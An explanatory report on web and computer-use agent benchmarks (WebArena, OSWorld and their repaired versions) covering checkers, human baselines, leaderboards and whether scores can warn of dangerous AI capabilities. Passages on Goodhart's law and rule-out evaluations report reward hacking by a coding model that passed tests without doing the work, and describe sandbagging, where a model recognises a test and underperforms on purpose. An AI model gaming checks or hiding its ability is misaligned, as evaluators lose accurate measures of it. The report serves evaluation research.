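# How Fast Web and Computer-Use Agent Benchmarks Saturate, and Whether Their Scores Can Warn of Risk

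## What agent benchmarks measure, and how a score could serve as a warning

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system must carry out in an environment such as a website, a desktop computer or a code repository. The system, called an agent, is usually a large language model with software that lets it click, type and run commands. A checker marks each attempt, and the score is the share of tasks completed. The best known benchmarks are WebArena (tasks on self-hosted websites), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Top scores rose from a few per cent, or little more, to near or past the human baseline within about three years. Some people read this rise as an early sign of AI systems that could act on their own, perhaps dangerously. Whether they are right depends on what the scores measure.

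### One desktop task, from instruction to verdict

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. In one of them, the agent must delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the Chrome browser. The environment is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Before each attempt, a program restores it to a saved state and opens whatever the task needs. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction in ordinary English, and returns a line of code, such as a click at a given pixel. The environment executes the code and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to declare the task impossible, or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions, which Xie and colleagues set at 15. FAIL is the right answer for 30 of the tasks, which ask for things the software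 cannot do.

The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries. In these first experiments, it passed on only the three most recent screenshots and actions, so the model lost anything that had appeared earlier. Such choices affect scores a good deal. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, completed 5% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12% when it also received a text list of the items on the screen. A score therefore reflects the model, scaffold and step budget together, and changing any of them can raise it.

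When the attempt ends, the checker fetches the browser's cookie data and tests whether Amazon's cookies have gone. It returns 1 or 0, or on some tasks a fraction for partial success. By design, the score doesn't depend on the steps the agent took, because earlier benchmarks that compared those steps with one recorded demonstration marked good alternatives as wrong. But checking only the end state can also produce wrong scores. A checker that looks only for Amazon's cookies will pass an agent that deleted every site's cookies and logged the user out everywhere. On other tasks, a checker can reject sound work because the agent saved it in a form the checker's author did not foresee. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours per task writing and testing the checker, roughly twice as long as they spent on the starting state.

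Human testers also attempted every OSWorld task and completed 72.36% of them, which is the benchmark's human baseline. The testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before, so "human level" on OSWorld means the level of a capable newcomer. An office worker with ten years of spreadsheet experience would presumably do better on the spreadsheet tasks.

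### Three meanings of saturation

People call a benchmark saturated when they can no longer learn about the best systems from its scores. They may mean that the best agents have passed the human baseline, are close to the ceiling (the highest score that the tasks and checkers allow), or are statistically tied, with gaps between them no larger than chance would produce.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are tied and their scores are near the ceiling. It calls a tie alone stagnation, because five models stuck at 30% may spread out again once somebody finds a better training method. It rejects the human baseline as a criterion, since two models can both beat people and still differ measurably from each other. The study's index is looser than its definition because it takes the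 best score so far as the ceiling, however low that score is, so in practice the index detects ties.

The index compares the gap Δ between the best and the fifth-best score with its standard error SE, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²)

S is near 1 for a tie and near 0 for clear separation, and it depends heavily on the error term. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark's size as the square root of its number of tasks, to keep a few enormous test sets from dominating. If the top score is 80% and the fifth-best is 76% on 400 tasks, the tasks count as 20 and S is 0.91, which they label very high saturation. Counting all 400 gives 0.15, which they label low. They report that the ranking of benchmarks changes little between the two conventions (a rank correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one benchmark in five keeps its label. The ranking is therefore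 more reliable than their finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

When a benchmark is used as a warning, its ceiling matters most, because an agent near the ceiling can improve a great deal while its score hardly changes. Scores can keep rising after they pass the human baseline. Tied scores can also keep rising, though they no longer show which system leads.

### From a higher score to a nearer risk

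The proposal to use test results in this way took shape in May 2023 with *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), in which 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and other research groups set out how AI developers might test for dangerous capabilities. They argued that before training a new frontier model, a developer can study weaker ones for "early warning signs", use them to forecast the new model's behaviour, and repeat the tests at intervals during training. In their view, a result that gave enough cause for concern should delay or stop the run. Shevlane's (2023) accompanying post on Google DeepMind's site, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, gave the idea its name. A year later, Google DeepMind (2024) was still working towards such a system, with methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding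 at a task it currently fails.

Shevlane and colleagues had purpose-built tests in mind. Reading a general agent benchmark as a warning requires more inferences. Suppose a new model scores 70% where its predecessor scored 60%. For this gain to warn of risk, the new model must have completed more tasks, rather than getting more bad work past the checker. The gain must come from skill that carries over to tasks outside the benchmark. That skill must be useful for causing serious harm, and someone with bad intentions, or a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, must be in a position to use it.

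Each step can fail. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a result on a test set predicts results on further tasks from that set, but that real-world tasks don't come from any test set. The link to harm is also weak, at least for web and desktop work. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyber-offence, long-horizon planning and AI development, and deliberately leave out generically useful skills, giving internet browsing as an example. They grant that browsing may matter, but a benchmark of web errands measures at most a precursor, a skill that a dangerous system would need and many harmless systems also have.

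A benchmark score can give useful early warning if it tracks the capability of concern, has room left to rise, is comparable over time, and rises early enough for someone to act.

Tracking is the hardest to secure, and Goodhart's law, discussed below, describes how it breaks down. The 2023 list of desirable qualities included room to rise, as a "wide difficulty spectrum", but most agent benchmarks offer less of it than their percentages suggest. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) points out that pass/fail marking gives a run that far outdoes the reference solution the same credit as one that barely passes. The paper also examines comparability in 57 model cards (the documents developers publish with new models) for seven companies' flagship models. Only about a third of the agent results in a card used the same benchmark, version, subset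 and scaffold as the company's previous flagship. For the rest, a reader cannot tell from the two cards alone how much the model improved.

The amount of warning depends on how long before the danger the precursor appears. Barnett and Thiergart sketch three cases. In the first, the one they hope for, the precursor appears early enough for developers to put safeguards in place. In the second, the gap is shorter than the interval between tests, so the danger arrives before the next test. In the third, the precursor and the danger appear together, perhaps because one change in training produced both, and there is no warning period.

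Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the delay into a formula. They place danger on a single scale and take as the estimate the highest level at which any test has caught the model. If the tests have the same sensitivity k everywhere on the scale, the chance that they have caught a model whose true level is y past a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−k(y − y*))

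With k = 1, testers have a 63% chance of detecting that a model one unit beyond the threshold has crossed it. Doubling k, the sensitivity of the tests, raises that chance to 86%. Bova and colleagues identify two ways testing can fail: testers can underestimate a model's true level, and they can notice the crossing late. No one yet knows k for any real set of tests, so the formula illustrates the problem but can't be used to make forecasts.

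### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the popular version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Benchmarks become targets almost as soon as they are released, because developers advertise their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

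| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its noise | The agent at the top of a leaderboard is partly the best and partly the luckiest, and scores lower on a rerun |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal part company at extreme values | Near the ceiling, most remaining failures come from faulty checkers, so further gains mean guessing what the checker wants |
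| Causal | Someone acts on the measure in a way that does not move the goal | A developer's training data contain the published solutions, and the score rises without the skill |
| Adversarial | An agent with other aims exploits the measure | A model makes the test pass without doing the work |

The regressional kind is unavoidable because every measure has noise. The harm depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law* shows that when errors follow a bell curve, optimizing the measure still helps the goal, though less than it seems to. But when errors are occasionally enormous, the highest scores can go with worse results. An exploit that unlocks a hundred benchmark tasks at once would be one of these enormous errors.

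The adversarial kind was hypothetical for a long time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left it aside on the grounds that the models of the day were too weak for such strategies. Four years later, Dong and colleagues reran a handful of command-line tasks and found two runs in which an OpenAI coding model had passed by reward hacking, meaning that it satisfied the test without doing what the test was meant to check.

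A hypothetical example shows how these effects combine in one score. A developer announces that its new model scores 70% on a benchmark of 200 tasks (140 passes), up from 60% for its old model (120 passes). Auditors read every passing run and find that the checker wrongly accepted 6 of the old model's passes and 14 of the new one's. Real completions therefore rose from 114 to 126, or 6 points. The auditors then write 200 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, show them to no developer, and mark the results by hand. The old model completes 114 and the new one 120, a rise of 3 points. Of the original 10-point gain, 3 points reflect general capability, 3 reflect tuning to this particular benchmark, and 4 come from the checker's mistakes.

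Chance could also account for some of the difference. With 200 tasks, and treating the two models' results as independent, a difference must reach 9 or 10 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The advertised gain is just large enough, but the 3 points that matter outside the benchmark are far too few.

Shevlane and colleagues recommended keeping some tests private to guard against tuning. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to settle whether secrecy helps.

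### False alarms, missed warnings and low scores

A benchmark score can lead to a false alarm, as it would for a reader who took the 10 points in the invented case at face value, or to a missed warning, when capability grows and the score does not reflect it. A ceiling on scores causes missed warnings, and it may lie well below 100%. If the checkers for 15 tasks in every 100 reject correct work, a flawless agent stops at 85%, and an observer may mistake the plateau for a slowdown in AI progress. The formula from Bova and colleagues covers only missed warnings, because they assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, but real checkers sometimes accept bad work. People who have seen several false alarms will also be slower to believe the next alarm.

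Developers who test for dangerous capabilities often rely on a low score more than on a high one. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the reasoning as an "inability argument". Testers list the strategies by which a model could cause an unacceptable outcome, then design simpler proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. If the model still fails after specialists have trained it for the proxy tasks, the testers conclude that the danger is absent for now. Such a test is a rule-out evaluation. Passing it is weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models can do the simpler tasks.

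Failing proxy tasks can be much stronger evidence than passing them, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model could carry out some dangerous strategy. A model that could would pass the proxy tasks 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time because the tasks are fairly easy. A fail would lower the reviewers' estimate from 20% to about 3%, while a pass would raise it only to 28%.

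Barnett and Thiergart seem to hold the reverse, that tests establish what a model can do and never what it cannot. The two views are closer than they sound, because a pass shows that the model can do that task but not whether it can carry out the dangerous strategy. A fail is evidence about the strategy only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security flaws, on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of memory errors. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. In the invented case, if poor scaffolding makes a dangerous model fail 40% of the time instead of 5%, a fail leaves the reviewers' estimate at its original 20%.

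A low score can mislead for other reasons too. A tight step budget cuts off an agent that would have finished. A broken checker fails correct work, which falsely reassures testers when the evaluation is meant to rule out a danger. A model may recognise the test and underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that extra training can bring out abilities when humans have no examples of them to train on. The model may also be able to cause harm in a way that the testers never thought of and that doesn't require the steps in the proxy tasks.

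Even a sound rule-out evaluation works only while models fail it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability arguments and that, as models cross the thresholds, later cases will rely instead on arguments that a capable system will not cause unacceptable harm.

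## WebArena: tasks on self-hosted websites

In July 2023, two months after Shevlane and colleagues' proposal, a group at Carnegie Mellon University released *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for web browsing. It uses working copies of ordinary websites that researchers can run on their own machines, so the pages stay the same from one test to the next.

### Sites, templates and checkers

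The group sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories and built one site for each of the four most common. The sites were an online shop with some 90,000 products, a forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of GitLab (where programmers store and discuss code) and the administration pages of an online store. They added a map, an offline Wikipedia, a calculator and a scratchpad. The agent starts logged in as a user with an account history, such as a shopper with more than 35 orders over two years.

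The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks that are filled in 3.3 ways on average. Two tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" means copying one code project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" means copying many. Tasks from the same template still resemble each other, so the 812 tasks provide less information than 812 unrelated ones would. At a score of 70%, the margin of error is between about 3 points either way, if every task counts separately, and about 6, if each template counts once.

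Three kinds of checker score the attempts. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses them, gives their names in the code as string_match, url_match and program_html. The string check compares the agent's answer with a reference. Depending on the task, it requires an identical answer, accepts any answer that contains the reference, or uses a language model (GPT-4 in 2023) to judge whether the two mean the same. The URL check compares the final page's address with the expected one. The program check looks for a change on the site. For example, when the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, a short program finds the newest post, confirms that it is in the "nyc" forum and searches its text for "a car in NYC".

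Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible. The shop lists no contact number, for instance, so an agent asked for one should answer "N/A". When Zhou and colleagues included a line in the prompt telling GPT-4 that it could declare a task impossible, the model gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70%. Without that line it scored 14.41%, the best launch result. The published rates imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible, so a program that always answered "N/A" would have scored 4.4%, close to the 5.05% that Google's text-bison-001 scored.

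For the human baseline, five computer science graduate students attempted 170 tasks, one from each of 170 templates. They completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds on average. Recordings show that half of their failures came from misreading the request, answering only part of it or leaving the work unfinished. One student, for example, gave a travel distance instead of a travel time. *WebATLAS* (2025) nevertheless takes the 78.24% figure as a sign that many WebArena tasks cannot be done at all. The students had an advantage on GitLab because, as Zhou and colleagues admit, an average user may not know what a merge request is. With only 170 attempts, the margin of error on the baseline runs from about 72% to 84%.

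### The climb from 14% to 74%

A community tracker of published scores, run by Steel, listed 52 systems in late November 2026. The table shows the main increases. Every score after the first comes from the system's own developer.

| Date | System | Model or method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhou and colleagues' baseline | GPT-4 | 14.4% |
| April 2024 | SteP | High-level plans written by people | 33.5% |
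| August 2024 | Jace AWA-1.5 | Undisclosed | 57.1% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | GPT-4o's vision plus reinforcement learning | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | Undisclosed | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code + GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro and a 72-billion-parameter vision model | 71.6% |
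| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.3% |

The gains in the table come from both better models and better scaffolds, which are easiest to separate by holding the model fixed. WebArena's own team ran GPT-4o with a plain prompt in May 2024 and got 13.1%. A month later, another group let GPT-4o search through several possible courses of action and reached 19.2%. In December 2025, GPT-4o reached 54.6% with a scaffold called WebOperator. Steel warns that the version of GPT-4o WebOperator used can't be determined, but every version dates from around 2024, so most of the 41-point gain over the plain prompt probably came from the scaffold.

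In May 2024, GPT-4o's 13% score on WebArena looked like evidence that it could not do routine web work, and no one showed otherwise for 19 months. Some of the later gain may come from tuning to these particular sites, since the 812 tasks are public.

Gains from better models are harder to isolate because few teams run several models through one scaffold on the full set. Much of Operator's jump to 58.1% probably came from training, since it builds on GPT-4o. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 reached 58.9% in February 2026 by operating the browser without external tools. But a strong model in a simple scaffold can still do badly. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT 5.5, a later model than any in the table, with budgets of 15 and 25 steps. It scored 26% to 31% on a 165-task subset, and 35% to 38% after people corrected successes wrongly marked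 as failures.

Small score differences on WebArena mean little. In October 2026, NVIDIA reported that one of its models scored 50.25% at full precision and 50.86% when compressed to fit in 24 gigabytes. Compression does not normally make a model more capable, so the five-task difference is most likely noise.

Many papers that report a "WebArena" score did not run all 812 tasks. *WAREX* (2025) covers 660 because of problems setting up the map site. One team reported 65.1% in September 2024 on the forum tasks alone, a score that doesn't measure performance on the other sites. WebArena-Lite, the subset that Gan and colleagues used, is popular because it is cheaper to run and its makers screened the tasks for quality. Full runs can also differ in prompting and scoring. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes extra starting prompts for each category of task and a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges on answers.

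The top score's denominator is also a problem, because WebTactix's developers report 594 passes and 205 failures but left out 13 tasks marked N/A. Counting all 812 tasks gives 73.2%. Both the reported score and this one are below the human baseline of 78.24% but within its margin of error. No system on Steel's list, reproduced or not, has scored above 78.24%, so WebArena is one of the benchmarks where agents have come near the human baseline without demonstrably passing it. The WebTactix result would also be hard to reproduce exactly, because its public code calls DeepSeek through a name that the company can point to a newer model.

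No one has posted a higher score since February 2026, although much stronger models have appeared. This probably reflects a loss of interest more than a limit on ability. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported a score on a repaired version of WebArena instead.

### Raw trajectories as a safeguard

Since September 2024, WebArena's maintainers have required leaderboard submissions to include raw trajectories, citing transparency. A trajectory records what the agent observed and did at each step. A month earlier, a proprietary system led the leaderboard by 20 points, and its developer had released neither code nor trajectories.

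Reading an agent's trajectories carefully could reveal problems that its success rate doesn't show. If an agent gives the date of the last shampoo order without opening the order history, it either guessed or got the answer elsewhere, perhaps from its training data. A reader could also spot an agent that left the test websites to look up solutions, or one that passed the URL check because it happened to stop on the right page. Outsiders can also use the trajectories to recount the passes and rescore the same runs with a better checker.

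Trajectories offer much less protection against tuning. If a developer has spent months adjusting prompts to these 812 tasks, the submitted logs will still look legitimate, and logs of the best run don't show how many earlier runs the developer discarded. The rule also depends on someone reading the logs, and at the original limit of 30 steps per task, a full submission can contain more than 24,000 steps. The rule applies only to the maintainers' own list. Steel's tracker, for example, includes a score of 66.9% for a system called DeepSky Agent, though Steel found no public source for it other than a row in another tracker.

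### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* describes how researchers at ServiceNow, a business software company, repaired the benchmark in 2025. They kept the websites, audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and corrected checkers that did not match their tasks.

One task originally asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents interpreted "full address" differently, and one replied with a sentence that included the street, town, county and country. The new version, shown in ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* release notes, asks for a name, a state and a zip code in labelled fields.

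ServiceNow next changed how answers are compared. Under the old "contains the reference" rule, an agent asked for one customer's name could list every customer on the page and pass. The new comparators are specific to each data type, so they count "Jan" and "January" as the same month, and they reject answers with extra or missing items. ServiceNow also removed the language-model judge, because its verdicts could vary from run to run, and had to reword some tasks as a result. In one example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, a request to extract the main criticisms of a product became a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. The new version is easy to mark exactly, but it tests filtering instead of the reading and judgment that the original required.

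ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* requires agents to return a structured answer that states what kind of work they did (retrieving information, changing something or navigating), whether they succeeded, and any data they found. According to its documentation, some retrieval tasks had checked only that the agent reached the right page, so an agent passed even if it ran out of steps there or never fetched the data. Agents now fail in both cases.

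For tasks that change something, the checker reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the site. It looks for the request that should have made the change and for the site's response. Changes to a page's layout no longer break the check, and researchers can re-score an old run without restarting the websites. ServiceNow describes this as verifying the site's backend state, but the log records requests and responses, not the contents of the database.

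The difference matters for agents that don't click. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) introduces Baya, an agent that can use a site's programming interface. Baya can create the forum post a task requires and still fail, because it never sends the request a browser would have sent. Its developers went back to the older outcome checks, kept ServiceNow's revised instructions and used 581 single-site tasks for their main comparison. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded. The verified version therefore already has variants, and even its "Hard" subset has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 in the current documentation.

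On the one baseline agent tested, the new checks reduced wrong failures by about 11%. The agent's score did not necessarily rise by the same amount, because the stricter checks also remove wrong passes, which lowers scores. One agent is also too few to show how the leaderboard would change, and an agent that had benefited from the old URL checks could easily drop in rank.

Recent scores on WebArena Verified come from developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4, which could use both screenshots and the page's underlying structure, and 65.4% for GPT-5.2. This 1.9-point gap is not statistically significant. With 812 tasks, and treating the two runs as independent, it would need to be about 4.6 points. The same two models were almost 28 points apart on a repaired version of OSWorld, so someone who watched only WebArena Verified would have seen hardly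 any progress. GPT-5.4's score also can't be compared directly with the human baseline, which is 11 points higher, because the students who set it worked on the old tasks under the old checkers.

### WebArena-Pro

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 new tasks, each with its own template, on 20 self-hosted applications modelled on products such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb. The applications are reset before every task, whereas in WebArena one task's changes can persist and affect the next. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the best agent scored 37.0%, well below the top score on WebArena. In the paper's November version, the best agent scored 62.3%.

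The addition of audio and video accounts for little of the benchmark's regained room for improvement. Audio or video matters in 79 of the 300 tasks. The two leading agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 57.0% of these and 64.3% of the rest. Dropping every media task would raise their scores by only two points. However, Opus 5.5 completed just 15% of the 20 tasks that an agent can't solve without the audio.

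The 50-step limit holds back weaker scaffolds much more than the leaders. With the paper's generic scaffold, 52% of failed runs ended at the limit, compared with 3.5% for Claude Code and 8.0% for Codex. Even if all those Claude Code and Codex runs had succeeded, neither agent would have gained more than about three points. The limit is also slightly looser for the coding agents, because some of their looks at the page don't count as steps.

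Most of the headroom comes from harder tasks. The developers ran an agent on each draft task and discarded those it solved on the first attempt. With the same scaffold and step limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.0% on a separate development set of 100 easier tasks and 29.3% on the 300 test tasks. Tasks that span several applications are also harder. Codex completed 67.2% of the single-site tasks and 52.1% of the cross-site ones.

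Better scaffolds removed part of that headroom. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3% with the generic scaffold and 48.0% with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The launch figure of 37.0% was therefore a poor guide to what the models of the day could do, as 13% had been for GPT-4o.

WebArena-Pro also brings back the language-model judge that ServiceNow had removed. Each task has a short list of criteria. Unless a criterion has one unambiguous result, it goes through a fixed check, then pattern matching, then the judge, and passes as soon as one of them accepts it. The later graders can credit correct work that the fixed check missed, but they can only add passes. The judge agreed with human annotators on 89.5% of criteria. The paper's results table has no human score to compare agents with. Kimi 3.1 Pro is third at 60.7%, five tasks out of 300 behind the two leaders, which is too small a gap to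 rank the three.

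## OSWorld: desktop tasks and the passing of the human baseline

Agents have passed the human baseline on OSWorld, though none has demonstrably beaten the students who set the baseline on WebArena. In April 2024 the best agent completed 12.24% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, against 72.36% for human testers. By August 2026 the best verified score was 90.2%. Part of that rise came from repaired tasks, larger step budgets and repeated attempts, and the human score is easier to beat than it sounds.

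### The tasks and the people who tried them

Nine student authors spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months building the benchmark. Xie and colleagues collected most of the 369 tasks from tutorials, how-to sites and question-and-answer forums, and adapted 84 from earlier benchmarks. In all, 268 tasks use one program, such as a browser, a spreadsheet or an image editor. The other 101 combine several, for example to update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of receipts. Eight tasks need Google Drive and often fail to start, because a change of network address can block the login. The maintainers let testers leave these out, so some OSWorld scores cover 361 tasks and others 369.

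The best agent at launch was GPT-4 working without screenshots, using only the accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen. Every agent completed fewer than 8% of the tasks that span several programs, while people completed 73%, about the same as on the other tasks. To test robustness, Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which one agent succeeded about half the time and changed only how the screen looked at the start. Shrinking the program's window cut the success rate from 51% to 15%, and covering the screen with unrelated programs cut it to 25%.

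The human testers, students new to these programs, spent less than two minutes on half of the tasks, though many others took 15 minutes or more. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why the testers failed 28% of the tasks, so the failures could come from unfamiliar software, carelessness, unclear instructions or broken checkers.

People can do better than 72%. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, describe how two graduate students worked out the shortest route they could find through every task, with access to the reference answers and the forum posts and tutorials behind the tasks. The students then carried out each route in the virtual machine and passed the checker on all 369 tasks. They knew what the checker would accept, which no ordinary tester does, so 100% would be too strict a standard for a first attempt. An experienced user would presumably score between 72% and 100%.

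Human baselines can differ even when the testers have similar backgrounds. People completed 88% of the 100 WebArena tasks that Xie and colleagues gave them under the OSWorld conditions. The graduate students who set WebArena's own baseline completed 78% of a different sample.

### The repair of July 2025

By mid-2025 many OSWorld tasks no longer worked as intended. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark had about ten people work for two months on some 300 reported faults. Most of the reports came from organisations that build or test agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Simular.

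Some faults came from the live web. Speedtest.net removed an export button that one task relied on, Budget.com began asking visitors to prove they were human, and other sites blocked the virtual machines as bots. Other faults came from timing. One task asks the agent to paste a screenshot where the cursor is. The setup program was supposed to put the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times in under a tenth of a second, but if the word processor was still loading, the agent started from the wrong state.

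Unclear instructions also caused problems. A request to join two data files did not specify what to do with the second file's header row. Checkers also rejected correct work. OSWorld had marked a request to change the background in the code editor VS Code as impossible, until an agent did it by installing an extension.

XLANG Lab replaced some blocked websites with equivalents, routed others through proxy servers, and moved booking dates further into the future. It loosened many checkers to tolerate slightly different colours, ignore currency signs that do not change a value, and accept any of several reference answers. The lab reports that it mainly changed the checkers and rewrote instructions only where it had to, to keep old and new scores comparable. The research organisation Epoch AI later reviewed the benchmark and found that the update had also changed most of the instructions.

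Most of the changes the lab lists make tasks easier to pass. Companies that compete on the leaderboard supplied many of the reports, and a company has little reason to report a checker that wrongly passes its own agent. The repair seems to have had a moderate effect on scores, between almost nothing and about 8 points. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the maintainers' workbook of results up to 7 August 2026, and four of the systems in it also have scores from before the repair at the same step budget. Two versions of UI-TARS, a ByteDance model, rose from 26.9% to 27.4% and from 24.6% to 25.8%. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 rose from 41.4% to 45.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 28% to 35.6%. The comparison is rough, since most of these are single runs and the maintainers wrote their own versions of some agents.

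The lab also began running the tests itself. Until then each developer had used its own copy of the environment, and XLANG Lab complained that some had modified tasks to get higher scores. To get on the verified board, a developer now submits its agent's code, and the maintainers run it on rented Amazon servers. They use up to 50 virtual machines at once, which cuts a run from more than ten hours to less than one. Xie and colleagues also let a "trusted institution" send them the logs of its own run instead, according to the benchmark's site.

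### Verified and self-reported scores

The table lists the successive records on the verified board from August 2025, and the best score by a model without an elaborate scaffold.

| Date on the board | System | Attempts per task | Step budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 1 | 150 | 60.8% |
| 3 October 2025 | GTA1 with GPT-5 | 1 | 100 | 63.4% |
| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 10 | 100 | 69.9% |
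| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 10 | 100 | 72.6% |
| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 100 | 74.5% |
| 17 April 2026 | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 100 | 78.3% |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3, a model specialised in computer use | 1 | 100 | 80.4% |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 100 | 83.6% |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 1 | 100 | 90.2% |
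| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, model alone | 1 | 100 | 86.0% |

When XLANG Lab released the repaired version of OSWorld, it judged the benchmark "far from saturated" and calculated that CoACT-1 had reached 84.4% of human capability by dividing the agent's score of 60.76 by the students' score of 72. Less than five months later, an agent had passed the students' score.

Developers also report their own scores. In October 2026, the tracker Steel.dev ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first on OSWorld with a self-reported 86.1%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, averaged over five runs. When a model has both a self-reported and a verified score under similar conditions, the two are close. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, and their verified scores are 62.9% and 86.0%. This suggests that developers were not inflating their results.

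Sources differ on who first surpassed the human level. Simular (2025), the company behind Agent S3, announced in December that it was the first, but the AGI Company had claimed 76.26% for its OSAgent in October. Steel.dev notes that the AGI Company trained the agent on OSWorld's own virtual machines, so some of that score may reflect tuning to the benchmark.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, an article in the Italian trade magazine Digitalic, said that a machine had for the first time proved more reliable than an expert operator. The article also listed several of Epoch AI's reservations, but its comparison with an expert has no basis in the benchmark, because the students who set the human baseline were beginners in the programs tested.

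A place on the leaderboard also has commercial value. UiPath, an automation company, issued a press release about a "No. 1 ranking" for its agent with Claude Opus 4.5. The workbook lists that agent at 67.1% in late December 2025, when Simular's two entries that made ten attempts at each task already had higher scores. UiPath's claim is true only among systems that tried each task once.

### Step budgets, scaffolds and repeated attempts

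The original experiments stopped an agent after 15 steps, but nearly all the leading entries now allow 100. The verified leaderboard has results for several systems at different step limits.

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
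| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points from the larger step budget, as much as a new generation of models might bring. The two older Claude models gained nothing after 50 steps, presumably because they were stuck. The budget therefore affects the measured gap between models. Sonnet 4.5 led Sonnet 4 by 12 points at 15 steps and by more than 21 at 100 steps. A tester who had kept the 2024 limit for consistency would have seen only about half of the improvement.

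A step can also include several actions. Abhyankar and colleagues point out that an agent can click on a field, type a word and press Enter after looking at the screen once. A LibreOffice Calc task needs 13.6 single actions on average, but only 5.9 steps if the agent groups the actions that one screenshot allows. Such grouping may explain how GBOX Agent reached 64.2% with a budget of 15 steps.

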